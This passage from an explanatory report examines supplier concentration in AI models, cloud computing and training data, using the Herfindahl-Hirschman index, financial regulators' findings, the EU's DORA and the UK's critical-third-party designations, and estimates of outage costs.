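### Measuring concentration across an economy

A whole economy can be fragile even if each business in it has chosen its suppliers sensibly. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of all suppliers' market shares in per cent:

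HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

A monopoly has an index of 10,000 (100²), and a market with ten equal-sized suppliers has an index of 1,000 (10 × 10²). The 2023 US merger guidelines classify a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

Menlo Ventures estimates that 40 per cent of spending on model APIs goes to Anthropic, 27 per cent to OpenAI and 21 per cent to Google. The squares of these shares add up to 2,770 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and the remaining 12 per cent can add at most 144. Andreessen Horowitz estimates OpenAI's share at 56 per cent, which contributes 3,136 by itself. Either set of figures puts the market well above 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market in the US merger guidelines.

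The index can still miss the risk of a joint failure, because it treats suppliers as separate. Suppose ten model providers have 10 per cent of the market each. Eight rent their computers from the same cloud company, and the other two each use a different one. The index is only 1,000 for the model providers, but 6,600 (80² + 10² + 10²) for their cloud companies. A failure at the largest cloud company could stop 80 per cent of the market.

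Training data can have the same problem. If developers used Dolma 3, DCLM and FineWeb equally, the index calculated by dataset would be about 3,330. But Common Crawl supplies 97 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3 and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb, so the index calculated by source would be about 9,800.

A market can therefore become less concentrated without becoming much safer. OpenAI's share of the AI uses disclosed by the world's largest banks fell from about half to about a third over roughly the 18 months to the end of 2025, as banks turned to Anthropic, Google and others, according to Banking Exchange's *Banks Reduce Reliance on OpenAI Models, Analysis Reveals*. This probably lowered the concentration index for models, but if the banks reach all three companies' models through the same cloud, an outage of that cloud would stop as much as before.

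Many surveys also don't provide the market shares that the index needs. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 76 per cent of the financial companies surveyed used OpenAI's models, 57 per cent Google's and 35 per cent Anthropic's. The percentages add up to 168 because many companies use more than one provider. They show how many of the companies an outage at OpenAI could affect, but not how much of their work would stop.

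For outages, a more useful measure than the index is the largest share of users that could lose service if any one component failed. Calculating it would require dependency maps for many businesses, and few authorities have anything close to that.

### What financial authorities have found

Financial regulators have looked at this problem in more detail than most, because banks depend on one another as well as on shared suppliers. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), created by the G20 countries, monitors risks that could spread across borders. Its October 2025 report on AI in finance (FSB, 2025) includes a case study of the AI supply chain that lists three sources of vulnerability: how critical the suppliers are, how concentrated they are, and how hard they are to replace.

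The report also found that authorities were still at an "early stage" of tracking these risks. Dependence on outside suppliers was among the hardest to monitor, partly because data was lacking, according to Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025).

By August 2026, the FSB's main worry was cyberattacks. Its chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, warned G20 ministers that advanced AI could change the speed and scale of attacks. He thought this could undermine confidence across the financial system, especially because so many firms rely on the same few suppliers (Infosecurity Magazine, *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*). *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) adds that Bailey urged firms to prepare for disruption at several companies or shared technologies at once.

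The UK has some of the most detailed figures. The table compares the two latest surveys by the Bank of England and the FCA, using the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) and the summary by Lewis Silkin.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems from outside suppliers | About 33% | 39% |
| Top three cloud companies' share of reported suppliers | 73% | 79% |
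| Top three model companies' share of reported suppliers | 44% | 54% |

The rise in concentration is plausible but uncertain. Legal 500 notes that the respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the surveys, and that most of the detailed 2026 results come from only 105 firms. The 2026 categories are also slightly different, covering "cloud and compute" and "model API" providers. The shares count relationships rather than money or requests, which may partly explain why the top three model companies have a much smaller share here than in Menlo Ventures' estimate of spending.

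A workshop of the AI Consortium, the Bank of England's panel of outside experts, concluded that the concentration comes from the nature of AI, especially the models and the computers that run them, and that firms have few alternatives. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), the workshop based this partly on a survey of its leaders' own professional contacts, which is weak evidence.

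In its later report, the panel predicts that AI use will probably spread faster than suppliers become easier to replace, according to HeadTopics' *Bank of England*, a summary of a German newspaper article. The warning is somewhat more credible because the panel includes employees of Amazon and Microsoft, which gain little from a warning about dependence on large suppliers.

### Whether regulators oversee any AI model provider

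As of early December 2026, neither the EU nor the UK had placed a stand-alone AI company such as OpenAI or Anthropic under its system for overseeing critical suppliers to the financial sector. Both systems cover Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell access to AI models through their clouds.

The EU's system comes from its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which sets rules for how financial firms manage technology risks. Financial firms must keep registers of their technology contracts, and EU regulators used these to find the most important suppliers (ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes the process). The Act has four criteria:

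- the effect that a supplier's failure could have on the financial system;
- the importance of the firms that use the supplier;
- how far those firms rely on it for critical work;
- how easily they could replace it.

These resemble the furniture shop's questions about damage, replacement and shared failure. But they don't include how often the supplier fails, so being on the list doesn't suggest that a supplier is unreliable.

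In November 2025, the regulators named 19 companies, which Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes as cloud companies, data centres, network providers and suppliers of specialised financial technology. CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* confirms that the list included no pure AI company as of 2 December 2026. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said that AI companies were interested in joining and would probably meet the criteria in future, but gave no date. An official at Ireland's central bank expected an AI company on the list "sooner rather than later".

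The UK took longer to name any suppliers. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had monitored the risk since 2017, and Parliament created the legal powers in 2023 (HM Treasury, 2024). In April 2026, the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that these powers were "sitting unused", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

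In July, the government named its first four "critical third parties": the British or European arms of Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November it added five suppliers of services such as payments, market data and investment software: BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). The Treasury Committee has said that the government may need to add specific AI companies as financial firms use AI more (Lewis Silkin, *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime*, 2026).

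A designated company in the UK has to test how it would cope with severe scenarios, report incidents to regulators and affected customers, and assess its own resilience. Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* adds that regulators can also order a review by outside experts. But the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* says oversight covers only the services that matter to the whole financial system. A bank that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud therefore can't assume regulators oversee the model service too. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) stresses that banks remain responsible for checking their suppliers and planning for failures.

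Designation also doesn't prevent outages. A Google Cloud failure disrupted several European financial firms for hours in October 2026, and Microsoft had its 24-hour outage in November, about a year after the EU had put both companies on its list. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that the EU's control over such companies may be limited, even though the list includes some European subsidiaries.

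A list can also omit an important supplier. Cloudflare was not on the first EU list, but it had a large outage on 18 November 2025, the day regulators published the list. The outage disrupted several online brokers and trading platforms, and Cloudflare had another, shorter one within three weeks, according to A-Team Insight. Financial firms may depend on Cloudflare through another supplier without having a contract with it. Regulators who rely on contract registers can easily underestimate the importance of such a company.

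Neither system directly protects the furniture shop, because both exist to protect finance. The shop may still benefit if a cloud company improves services that banks and shops share.

### Estimates of a large outage

Insurers also need to know how much a shared failure could cost, because thousands of customers could claim at once. The nearest comparisons for an AI outage come from cloud computing and security software. *Cloud Down* (2018), a report by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the modelling company AIR Worldwide, estimated that an outage of three to six days at one of the three largest cloud companies would cost US businesses about $7 billion to $15 billion, of which insurers would pay $1.5 billion to $3 billion.

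In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. Parametrix, which insures businesses against cloud outages, estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. It expected cyber insurance to cover no more than 10 to 20 per cent of these losses.

Frightening damage estimates can help insurers and modelling companies sell their products. These companies also lose money if they set prices using estimates that are too low, so their commercial interest doesn't necessarily inflate the figures.

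Neither estimate applies directly to AI. Many businesses can manage longer without a chatbot than without their computers. Insurance may also pay for very few AI outages, since many cyber policies cover lost income only after a waiting period, often eight to twelve hours, and few AI incidents last that long.

Any estimate of an outage's cost to the whole economy depends heavily on a few large users, and information about them is missing. If 100,000 businesses each lose $100 an hour, an eight-hour outage costs $80 million. If 1,000 larger businesses each lose $10,000 an hour, they add another $80 million. In the 2026 UK survey, the ten respondents with the most AI systems had 43 per cent of all the systems reported and 62 per cent of the most important ones.

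Governments have also started to consider longer losses of access. After the US export order of June 2026, the UK government began an urgent study of what losing access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI would cost the economy, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Fakti.bg's *UK Urgently Assesses Economic Impact of Potential Loss of Access*.

### Whether a few large suppliers are safer than many small ones

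A large supplier's faults affect many customers, but it may also have fewer of them. It can pay for security specialists, several data centres and engineers who work at night, none of which the furniture shop can afford. Form3, one of the companies the UK has designated, runs its payment services on several clouds at once, which few of its customers could do alone.

Suppose 1,000 businesses each run their own server, and each server is down 2 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Each business loses 175 hours a year, and about 20 are down at any moment. If they all move to one supplier that is down 0.5 per cent of the time, each loses only 44 hours a year, but all 1,000 are down at the same time.

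Each business is better off with the shared supplier, but whether the economy is better off depends on what customers can do during an outage. If one furniture shop goes offline, its customers buy elsewhere and the economy loses almost nothing. Even if every furniture shop goes offline, many people will buy a table the next day. But if every payment company goes offline, some people can't buy food or medicine. Concentration is therefore much more worrying in payments or hospitals than in furniture.

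The first annual report under DORA found that outside suppliers caused about a third of financial firms' technology failures (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). To judge whether suppliers are safer than the alternatives, regulators would also need to know how much of the firms' technology comes from suppliers and how many firms each failure affected.

Advanced AI could strengthen both sides of the argument by helping attackers find software flaws more easily. Small companies that are slow to install fixes would be in more danger, but attackers could also more easily find a flaw in a shared service, which would expose everyone who uses it.

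The Financial Policy Committee took a compromise position in 2021. It warned that reliance on a few suppliers could increase the risk to financial stability "in the absence of greater direct regulatory oversight". The committee accepted that firms would go on using large suppliers, and relied on regulators to make those suppliers more resilient. This approach seems reasonable for cloud companies, which have the money and staff to meet stricter rules.

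The claim that large suppliers are more secure applies less well to some shared parts of the AI supply chain, because a small supplier can still have a great many users. Common Crawl and LiteLLM are both examples, so the claim is no reason to think either is secure.
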